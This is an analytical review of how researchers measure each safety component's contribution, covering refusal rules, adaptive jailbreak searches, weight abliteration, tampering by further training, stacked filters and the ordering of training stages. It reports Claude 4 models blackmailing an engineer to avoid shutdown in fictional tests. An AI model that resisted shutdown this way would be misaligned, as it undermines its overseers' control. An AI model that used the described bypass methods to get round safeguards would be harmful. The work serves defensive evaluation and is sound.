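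Finally, Maiorano put a real model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, behind the full stack. The block rates were identical to those of the refusal rules alone, so the model's own safety training made no measurable contribution. Maiorano does not conclude that the training is weak, because no version had the model without the rules. The grader also recognised a refusal in an answer only by the fixed phrase that the rules use. If Gemini refused in other words, the test would have counted the attack as unblocked.

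### SafeCoDe: a ranking that reverses

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ablations on two benchmarks and four models. The method, SafeCoDe, is for models that read both images and text, and it has two modules. The first, contrastive decoding, compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a noisy copy, and favours words that depend on what the image shows. The second uses a safety verdict from another model, which judges whether the request is safe in that scene, to make refusal words more or less likely at the start of the answer.

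MSSBench pairs the same request with safe and unsafe scenes and measures how often the model responds appropriately. A second benchmark, MOSSBench, measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. The table shows how much worse the scores get, in percentage points, when each module is removed, calculated from the published results.

| Model | MSSBench accuracy lost without contrastive decoding | MSSBench accuracy lost without verdict | MOSSBench refusals added without contrastive decoding | MOSSBench refusals added without verdict |
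|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 3.76 | 13.17 | 5.33 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.57 | 4.70 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Idefics-9B | 2.76 | 9.13 | 6.36 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.35 | 8.09 | 4.36 | 0.34 |

In all four models, the verdict matters more than contrastive decoding on MSSBench and less on MOSSBench. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the one for Qwen2.5 on MOSSBench is one or two prompts out of 300. Liu and colleagues write that removing contrastive decoding clearly hurts on MOSSBench and hurts less on MSSBench. Measured in percentage points, this is true of LLaVA and Idefics but not of Qwen3, the model they were describing.

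The benchmarks measure different errors, so this reversal may reflect the change in measure as well as the change in context. Comparing the two halves of MSSBench avoids this problem. One half is ordinary conversation, and in the other the model acts as an assistant that decides what to do in a physical scene. On Qwen3, the verdict raises accuracy by 17 points in the physical tasks but lowers it by 0.8 points in conversation, so its average contribution of about 8 points is a poor estimate of its effect in either half.

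The undefended model completes a two-by-two test, so the interaction between the parts can also be calculated. It is +3.9 points of MSSBench accuracy on Qwen3 and −6.4 on LLaVA, so parts that are synergistic on one model can be redundant on another. The Qwen3 figures need checking, because another of the paper's tables gives contrastive decoding alone exactly the same results as the full method on that model. This is probably a copying error, but if those figures were right, the verdict would contribute nothing on Qwen3.

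### Safety training after someone edits the model

A part may also have to keep working after other people modify a released model. Anyone with the weights can try to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after such an edit, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The versions differed in the safety data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One was a baseline trained on unfiltered text, and the others used various combinations of safe-only text, unsafe text rewritten as educational material, tags marking harmful content and example refusals.

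The version with safe-only and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but answered many of them afterward. Adding either tags or example refusals made refusals more durable, and the version with both changed least. A developer who compared the versions only before the edit would give the tags and example refusals no credit for safety, and might leave them out.

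Agnihotri and colleagues also conclude that refusal-only training is easy to neutralise, but they did not test it, because none of their six versions had example refusals without the rewritten text. In the combinations they did test, example refusals helped. With 50 harmful prompts and one trained model per version, small differences between versions could be noise.

Their results depended heavily on the grader. On a small set of answers, ChatGPT-5's verdicts correlated with human labels at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases. SmolLM2, which belongs to the same family as the six versions, classified nearly all answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classified as compliance. A study that graded only with SmolLM2 would have found almost no difference between the versions, and so almost no contribution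 from any of the data.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

A module can get credit for stopping a fixed set of attacks but may fail against an attacker who knows about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) therefore argues for adaptive testing, in which attackers tailor their attacks to the defence and spend considerable resources on improving them. Such attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original tests of most of these defences had found rates near zero. An ablation that used the original tests could have credited a module with almost all of the gain even if an informed attacker could get past it.

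An attacker who can choose among several attacks will use the one that works best against the version at hand. Module i's contribution is then

L*(i) = max over a of ASR(N without i | a) − max over a of ASR(N | a),

where a is an attack. In the invented example at the start of this section, the attacker would paraphrase against the full method and succeed 20% of the time. Without A, the original prompts work better and succeed 35% of the time, and without B, the paraphrases succeed 45% of the time. A is therefore worth 15 points and B is worth 25. A's value is different from its contribution in either column of the table, because the attacker changes tactics when A is gone.

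No search is certain to find the best attack, so each measured attack success rate is a lower bound. The difference between two lower bounds can overstate or understate a module's contribution. If the search works badly against the full method, the removed module gets too much credit. Researchers need to run a new search against every version, with the same budget and comparable skill.

Bayoumi and colleagues compared fixed prompts with an attacker that could make up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The attacker was another language model, which revised its prompts after reading the replies. They tested two defences that change the prompt. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message, and spotlighting marks that message as data to process, not instructions to follow. A layered defence combines both with a check in which the model reviews its own answer.

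| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the two prompt defences, self-reminder and spotlighting, do about equally well against fixed prompts, but self-reminder does much better against repeated attempts. Its gain over no defence rises from 13.7 to 31.4 points, while spotlighting's rises only from 14.7 to 16.4. Bayoumi and colleagues say that the fixed test ranks the two in the wrong order, but the defences differ by only three requests on that test, which is too few to rank them. On Qwen, neither test shows a clear difference between them.

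On Qwen, the attack success rate against the layered defence rises from 9.7% with fixed prompts to 45.0% when the attacker gets ten attempts. The rate without a defence rises even more, so the defence's gain over no defence grows from 24.3 to 29.3 percentage points. However, the share of successful attacks it prevents falls from 71% to 39%.

Most of the increase in attack success came from making repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, attacks on the layered defence succeeded for 11 requests with fixed prompts, 41 with ten attempts by an attacker that could not see the replies, and 48 with ten attempts by one that could. The difference between 41 and 48 isn't significant. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model that did not know which defence it faced, so a stronger or better-informed attacker might gain more from adapting.

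Bayoumi and colleagues measured the answer check's contribution on fixed prompts by grading the answers it had replaced. Without the check, attack success would have been 18.3% instead of 9.7% on Qwen, and 6.0% instead of 4.0% on Llama. They give no equivalent figures for ten attempts, so the check's contribution against a persistent attacker is unknown.

Replaying old attacks would be a poor substitute for a new search. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once against Llama with the same defence. New searches are practical for models of this size. All eight runs with ten attempts took about 165 hours in total on one consumer graphics card, so each additional version would take roughly 20 hours.

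### Stating where a contribution holds

No finite set of tests can show that a part contributes in every context. Two settings for each of the six contexts in the earlier table make 64 combinations, and someone may invent a new attack after the tests are over. But one context where the part doesn't help is enough to refute a general claim, so it makes sense to start with the contexts where the part is most likely to fail. If it still helps there, that is better evidence than good results on several similar benchmarks. CRAFT, for instance, found the same ranking of its rewards on two benchmarks, but both tests used the same model.

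A part's average contribution across contexts depends on the weight of each context, so a developer who reports an average still has to specify the contexts. For ordinary variation, such as the languages customers use, the developer can take the weights from expected traffic. Weighting attacks this way would be a mistake, because an attacker can use the most effective one every time.

A bounded claim states the context, the comparison and the side effects. For example, Bayoumi and colleagues found that adding the self-reminder to an undefended Llama-3.1-8B lowered attack success by 31 points (95% confidence interval 24 to 38) when their attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 requests. It also raised refusals on 250 harmless prompts by 15 points. This claim rests on one run and one grader, and it doesn't cover what the reminder adds to a model that already has other defences. The same reminder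 lowered attack success by only 14 points on Qwen2.5-7B, so the claim would be false if it didn't name the model.

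## Separating the stages of safety training

Training stages are harder to separate than filters, because each stage starts from the weights that the earlier stages produced. Removing an early stage means repeating all the later ones.

Order also becomes part of the method. If A and B are training stages and M₀ is the starting model, "both" can mean either of two models:

M(A, then B) = B(A(M₀)),  M(B, then A) = A(B(M₀)).

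The gain v(S) used so far is well defined only if each set of modules has a single attack success rate, but the rate for a set of training stages can depend on their order. Three stages form 8 sets but 16 ordered sequences, and six form 64 sets but 1,957 ordered sequences. Shapley values don't solve this problem because they also require v(S) to be the same in every order.

The order of training stages can matter when reinforcement learning follows safety training, because a model mostly learns from behaviour it already produces. If safety training has made harmful behaviour rare, there is little of it to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this a safety buffer. To test whether model size explained the buffer, the study put two base models through the same reinforcement learning as their instruction-tuned counterparts, and attributed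 the buffer to safety training. But whether earlier safety training helped or hurt depended on the design of the training environment.

Removing the last stage is easy, because developers usually save a copy of the model after each stage. Comparing these copies gives a cumulative table. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) makes this comparison for OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. After training on example answers, the model complied with more harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of it complying with harmless ones. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and after it this effect was no longer detectable. DPO therefore gets the credit in this sequence. But nobody trained a version in which the final stage, reinforcement learning, came straight after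 the first, and that might have removed the weakness too.

### The same two stages in both orders

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train four open models for safety and then helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, on tasks such as changing a patient's medication when the request doesn't give the new dose. Safety and helpfulness were each scored from 0 to 3, and Plaut repeated the experiment with three seeds.

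Let S be safety training and H helpfulness training. The persistence of safety is

Persist(S) = [Safety(S, then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)].

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training left the safety gain unchanged, and 0 means that it erased the gain. The persistence of helpfulness uses the same formula with the roles swapped. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, at both training strengths Plaut tried. Only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, and both confidence intervals included zero.

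Helpfulness training would therefore get some credit if it came last and almost none if it came first. This may be due more to how much room each score had to improve than to the order. Before training, one of the two graders gave the four models about 2.2 to 2.7 for helpfulness and only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective.

Order matters less for some methods. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), training for harmlessness before helpfulness gave an average score of 86.25%, compared with 82.09% for the reverse order.

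### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it changed Claude's safety training, compares several datasets and training stages. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers looked for training that would prevent this. Their main measure is the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

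| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

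The datasets in the second and third rows are fairly comparable, since they are about the same size and the assistant behaves well in both. To get the better responses, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them extra instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, then removed these instructions before training. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations. The 12-point difference therefore comes mainly from the quality of the responses.

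In the advice data, unlike the other datasets, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and Claude wrote the responses through a longer procedure. Either difference could explain the advice data's advantage. Using the longer procedure to write responses to the test-like dilemmas would help separate their effects.

Training on the advice data also gave better results on an automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the three tests without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have given the test-like data too much credit.

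### Does one step account for a 19-fold reduction?

Claude wrote the advice data in several steps. It invented a scenario based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. It drafted and revised the user's prompt, then wrote a response with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Kutasov and colleagues removed two of these steps, one at a time.

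| Advice data | Misbehaviour | Reduction from 22%, in points | Reduction as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting the response | 19% | 3 | 1.2-fold |
| Without rewriting the prompt | 2% | 20 | 11-fold |
| All steps | about 1% | 21 | 22-fold |

The paper states that rewriting the response "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate". The arithmetic is right, since 19% is 19 times 1%. But this is a leave-one-out result, so it doesn't show that rewriting alone would reduce the rate 19-fold. Every version with rewritten responses also had the earlier instruction to follow the constitution.

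The ratio is also uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues describe the 2% result as within the error bars, so the tests don't clearly distinguish 1% from 2%. If the true rate with all steps were 2%, the reduction would be 9.5-fold, but the difference in percentage points would only fall from 18 to 17.

It is also unclear why the step works. Rewriting gives the model a second attempt, shows it part of the constitution and may change the length and style of the response. A control in which Claude rewrites the response using general writing advice would show how much the constitution matters. The step's contribution probably also depends on which model writes the data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the drafting and rewriting steps, in which case removing the separate rewrite might make very little difference.

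### The missing version in the reinforcement-learning experiment

Kutasov and colleagues also tried an earlier stage, in which a base model trains on artificial documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model and put each through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

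| Version | Constitution documents | Chat data before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | Generic |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality, about harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality, about Claude's values and beliefs |
| Not trained | No | High-quality |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 gives the effect of the documents with generic chat data. Comparing version 2 with version 3 or 4 gives the effect of better chat data with the documents. But no version had the high-quality chat data without the documents, so the interaction between them can't be calculated. Good chat data might have achieved the same result alone, or it might work only because the model had already learned from the documents what the constitution means. Training two more versions without the documents, one on each kind of high-quality chat data, would settle this.

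Versions 1 and 2 each have results before and after reinforcement learning, so the experiment can also test the interaction between the documents and that stage. Kutasov and colleagues say this interaction is positive. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, says that the more aligned versions maintained their lead throughout. If reinforcement learning lowers both versions' rates by the same number of percentage points, the lead stays the same size and the interaction is zero in percentage points, but there is still synergy on a ratio scale.

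Kutasov and colleagues also say that the improvements from documents, high-quality chat data and more varied reinforcement learning stack. But they tested the varied training on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4's base model, where adding tool definitions and more complex system prompts to the training tasks made misbehaviour fall somewhat faster. That result doesn't show how much the variety adds to a model already trained on the documents and high-quality chat data.

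### When a later stage changes the verdict on an earlier one

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave every version the same later training. They tested the models by describing a situation and asking them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before later training | After later training |
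|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 9% |

The tests in the last column used a system prompt with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, so figures can be compared only within a column. Documents about aligned AIs improved results by 36 points before the later training and by 25 points after it.

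The documents about misaligned AIs made the base model six points worse, but after the later training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. A developer who tested only the base models would have blamed these documents for harm that the finished model didn't show. But the evidence that they hurt the base model is weak, because they made no difference on a second set of questions and the cost of pretraining limited the study to one run of each version.

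Removing discussion of AI from the ordinary text lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, a drop of 14 points. Adding the documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate by about 36 points, with or without this filter. The interaction is therefore about 36 − 14 − 36 = −14 points, and the filter is redundant when the documents are included.

When data enters training also matters. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining affected the base model more than spreading about ten times as many throughout, but the advantage disappeared after the later training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, with the usual way of generating text, base models were safest when safety data first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a safety-focused method of choosing among possible continuations, models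 were most robust when the safety data was there from the start.

### ConflictEval: when a second defence weakens the first

Developers may have to add a defence to a model that already has one, for example when someone asks them to remove personal data. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, built an evaluation called ConflictEval to measure what happens to the existing protection. They used two defences for each of three risks:

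- for safety, DPO and CAT, which trains the model to stay safe when small disturbances alter its input;
- for privacy, NPO and RMU, which make a model forget chosen data;
- for fairness, Unbias, which unlearns stereotypes, and TV, which subtracts a bias-related change from the weights.

Each defence can be applied before any of the four that target a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs. Across six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, that makes 144 combinations of pair and model.

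Let M₀ be the starting model, M₁ the model after the first defence and M₂ the model after both. If R is the score for the risk that the first defence targets, with higher scores worse, the relative regression rate is

RRR = [R(M₂) − R(M₁)] / [R(M₀) − R(M₁)].

The rate is the share of the first defence's gain that the second defence reverses. On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO lowers attack success from 65.35% to 46.70%, and adding NPO raises it to 50.95%. NPO therefore reverses 4.25 of the 18.65 points gained with DPO, a rate of 0.228. A rate of 1 means that the second defence reverses the whole gain, and a negative rate means that it reduces the first risk further.

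Meng and colleagues call a result a conflict if the second defence lowers the risk it targets while the risk targeted by the first defence rises. They found 57 conflicts among the 144 pairs.

| Risk treated first | Conflicts | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 | 48 |
| Safety | 18 | 48 |
| Privacy | 9 | 48 |

The study trained each pair only once and presents its counts as a description of those runs, not an estimate of how often conflicts would recur. Any increase in the first risk, however small, counts as a conflict. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the first one's gain, so another training run could easily show a decrease in that risk instead.

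One much stronger pattern is that CAT conflicted with an earlier fairness defence in all 12 cases (two defences on six models), reversing between 19% and 72% of the gain. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this. But CAT's learning rate was 200 times DPO's, and it made five passes through its data where DPO made two. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between methods, but CAT may do more damage because it changes the model more. Repeating those pairs with a lower learning rate and fewer passes for CAT would test this.

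### Comparing the finished models

Meng and colleagues apply DPO and RMU to Llama-3.2-1B and show that the order matters. RMU reverses 31% of the safety gain when it follows DPO, while DPO improves privacy further when it follows RMU. The table adds a second pair, calculated from their published scores. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model and order | Attack success | Other risk | RRR |
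|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO then RMU | 52.5% | Privacy, 0.066 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RMU then DPO | 55.5% | Privacy, 0.036 | −0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAT then TV | 28.7% | Fairness, 0.055 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TV then CAT | 0.0% | Fairness, 0.144 | 0.218 |

The relative regression rate measures safety in the first row and privacy in the second, so the two rates don't show which order produces the better model. The order without a conflict ends with slightly higher attack success, though a difference of three points on 404 prompts could be noise. On Qwen2.5-7B, both orders produce a conflict, but attack success is 28.7% when the safety defence comes first and zero when it comes last. The fairness score is better when the safety defence comes first. The rate is useful for checking whether an update damaged existing protection, but to choose an order, developers need to compare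 the finished models on every risk.

The same two methods, applied in the same order, can also have different effects on different models. When NPO followed DPO on Gemma-2-2B, it reversed 70% of the safety gain, but on the older Gemma-7B it lowered attack success further, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

### Testing a cause of the conflicts

Meng and colleagues suspected that a second defence can push the model's internal activity back towards its state before the first. To test this, they found a direction u in the activity at each layer that influences a given risk. They then took a defended model and restored the activity along that direction to its value before the defence:

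h′ = h₁ − [(h₁ − h₀) · u]u,

where h₀ and h₁ are the layer's activity before and after the defence, and u has length 1. If the risk rises, the defence was relying on that change. The risk measure here was a quick substitute for full answers. For safety, it compared how likely the model was to begin by complying and by refusing.

They did this for 11 selected cases and then measured whether the second defence moved the activity in the opposite direction to the first. It did in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and in none of the other three. The size of the movement was a poor guide to how much protection was lost. NPO reversed 70% of DPO's gain on Gemma-2-2B with an opposing movement of only 0.05 on their scale, while CAT reversed 4.5% of NPO's gain on Qwen2.5-7B with an opposing movement of 1.32.

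The restoration test shows what a defence relies on, but not that the opposing movement caused the conflict. A more direct test would be to restore the relevant activity in the model with both defences to its value before the second was added, and check whether the lost protection returns.

Meng and colleagues instead changed the training, penalising the second defence for moving activity against the changes that supported the first. In six conflicts, this removed all the regression while keeping at least about 97% of the second defence's gain. This is better evidence for their explanation because the experiment manipulates the suspected cause. But they compared the penalty only with ordinary training. Testing an equally strong penalty on random directions would show whether the specific directions they penalised matter or whether any restraint on the second defence would help.

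### Deep Ignorance: two parts that cover different attacks

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined two methods to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of openly released models, even after someone tampers with the weights. They filtered the pretraining data, and the strong version of the filter removed 8.42% of the documents. They then applied circuit breaking, a later training stage that disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous material.

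The study used a full two-by-two design, testing 6.9-billion-parameter models with neither part, each part alone and both. All the models were pretrained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones didn't train on less text than the others. The test questions covered relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

| Attack | More effective part alone | Effect of combining them |
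|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Circuit breaking | More resistant |
| Automatically optimised prompts | Filter, on average | Similar |
| Disturbing the model's internal activity | Depends on the question format | More resistant |
| Further training on related scientific text | Filter | At most slightly more resistant |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking | Resistant |
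| Further training and supplying the answer | Neither | Not resistant |

The filter's advantage was largest against further training. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with existing defences added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. However, a filtered model could still use hazardous information in the prompt, while circuit breaking made it worse at doing so.

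O'Brien and colleagues call the two parts complementary. Parts can be complementary without interacting on a single attack, as in these invented success rates.

| Version | Further training | Answer supplied | Attacker picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Filter only | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Circuit breaking only | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Both parts | 30% | 30% | 30% |

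Against each attack, one part provides the whole gain and the interaction is zero. If the attacker can choose between the two attacks, neither part helps alone, but together they lower the attack success rate by 50 points, so the interaction is +50. The interaction would fall to zero if the attacker could combine the two attacks and still succeed 80% of the time. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted the combined attack.

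They also tried adding documents with deliberately false information about the hazardous subjects late in pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on the filter alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess the answers.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended the work on filtering to protein models by removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In models with at least 35 million parameters, filtering worsened predictions of viral proteins but not of other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This supports the claim that filtering is selective, but it doesn't replicate the earlier work combining filtering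 with circuit breaking.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the original filtered and unfiltered models. They dispute that missing information alone explains the difference in resistance, because the speed of relearning can also depend on training order and on how the weights represent the same model.

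## Safeguards stacked around one model

Developers often place several filters, classifiers or other defences around one model, expecting that if an attack gets past one, it will run into another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic behind this expectation. Compared with a single technique that fails 1% of the time, ten weaker techniques that each fail 10% of the time have only a one in ten billion chance of all failing together, provided that they fail independently. But if one attack in a hundred defeats all ten, that chance is at least 1%, or 100 million times higher.

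### The joint failure rate of two filters

Let b₁ be 1 if a harmful prompt gets past filter 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and define b₂ in the same way for filter 2. The failure rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of b₁ and b₂. The product b₁b₂ is 1 only when the prompt gets past both filters, so its average is the joint failure rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

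P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both filters fail on 20% of prompts, this becomes 4% + 16% × ρ.

| Correlation | Joint failure rate | Gain from adding the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 triples the joint failure rate, but the second filter still prevents 40% of the failures that the first one allows.

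The correlation between two filters' failures can reach 1 only if their failure rates are equal. For rates p₁ < p₂, the maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))). With failure rates of 3% and 72%, the correlation is only about 0.11 even if every prompt that gets past the strong filter also gets past the weak one. A low correlation between a strong filter and a weak one therefore doesn't show that they catch different attacks.

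Two filters can also appear correlated because they protect the same model. Suppose the model refuses half of all attacks on its own, and two unrelated filters each stop half of the rest. Attack success is 25% with either filter alone and 12.5% with both. Multiplying the two single-filter rates predicts 6.25%, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.33, all of which comes from the model.

### Seven safeguards and three kinds of shared failure

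Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open model from 2023, and then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable;
- an anomaly filter, which looks for odd strings of text without using a model;
- a guard classifier, a separate model that judges both prompts and answers;
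- a middle-layer probe and an early-layer probe, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity;
- a priming prompt, which encourages the model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

They set the thresholds of the two filters and two probes to block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The main attack was an automated search for fluent prompts, which they ran three times against each safeguard for 100 harmful requests. The table shows attack success on Vicuna for this search and two other attacks.

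| Safeguard | Fluent search | Rewriting attacker | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 32% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 32% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 29% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 5% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 0% |

Against the fluent search, the guard lowers attack success from 74% to 3%, and the aggregator lowers it to 65%. The other five safeguards make no measurable difference. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the fluent ones, so the credit it gets depends entirely on which attack the researchers choose.

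The rewriting attacker is a language model that learns from the replies. It got past the guard more than six times as often as the fluent search did, with about 24 prompts per request compared with 720. Against this attacker, the guard's gain over the undefended model is only 3 points, while the priming prompt has the largest gain of any safeguard, at 15. The guard's true gain may be larger, because each search against a safeguard in the main experiment started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, and a similar head start here would make every safeguard look weaker.

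Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three things that people may mean when they say that safeguards fail together:

- Same request: an attacker can get the same harmful request past each safeguard, but may need a different prompt for each.
- Same prompt: one prompt gets past both safeguards. The joint failure formula applies only to this case.
- Assembled stack: an attacker who faces all the safeguards at once finds a prompt that beats them all.

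For example, one wording of a request might pass only filter 1, and another only filter 2. An attacker could then get the request past either filter alone, but would need a third wording to get it past the two stacked together.

### Why the same requests get through

Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the results of the separate attacks, request by request, for every pair of safeguards. The correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 and averaged 0.585. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the safeguards have the same blind spots.

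To check this, they compared repeated attacks on the undefended model. Two such attacks had an average correlation of 0.62, which shared blind spots can't explain because there were no safeguards. Only five pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026. That difference is too small to matter, because the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

An invented example shows how such a correlation arises. Suppose 75 requests are easy, with a 94% chance of success for each attack, and 25 are hard, with a 14% chance. The attack succeeds 74% of the time overall, as it did on Vicuna. Two separate attacks both succeed on 66.8% of requests, while multiplying the overall rates predicts 54.8%. The correlation is

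(0.668 − 0.548)/(0.74 × 0.26) = 0.62.

Two safeguards that do nothing would show the same correlation. Without the repeated attacks as a control, researchers would blame the safeguards for a pattern that comes from the requests and the model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated the effect of difficulty directly, with the model

log-odds of success = α(d) + u(i),

where α(d) depends on the safeguard d and u(i) on how easy request i is. The standard deviation of u was 2.73, so the odds of success are about 15 times higher for a request that is one standard deviation easier. If difficulty were the only thing the safeguards had in common, this model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed 0.585. In a simpler calculation, they held constant each request's success rate on the undefended model, and the average correlation fell by 71%, to 0.171. Some of that remainder may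 still be difficulty, because three attacks per request measure it only roughly.

The guard's failures had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11 with those of the other safeguards. Its correlation of 0.11 with the likelihood filter is about the maximum possible given their failure rates of 3% and 72%, so the low values don't show that the guard complements the other safeguards.

The researchers had to remove another source of false correlation. An earlier version of the study used the same random numbers for searches against different safeguards. If neither safeguard blocks anything or changes the search's target, two such searches are identical, so the safeguards appear to fail together.

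### Noise from the grader and the model

Three kinds of noise affect these results, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each of them.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Two verdicts on the same answer | 4.7% disagreed |
| Grader, after a majority vote | Two votes on the same set of answers | Correlation of 0.926 |
| Text generation | The same prompts run again | 6.3% of answers differed |
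| Attack search, plus the noise above | Two attacks on the undefended model | Correlation of 0.62 |

The generation noise occurred even though the model always chose its most likely next word. Small differences in the arithmetic, which depended on which prompts the computer processed together, could change which of two almost equally likely words the model chose.

Because the grader does not correlate perfectly with itself, the measured correlation between any two safeguards can reach only about 0.93. Most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 comes from the attack search, so better grading alone would not make the comparisons much more precise.

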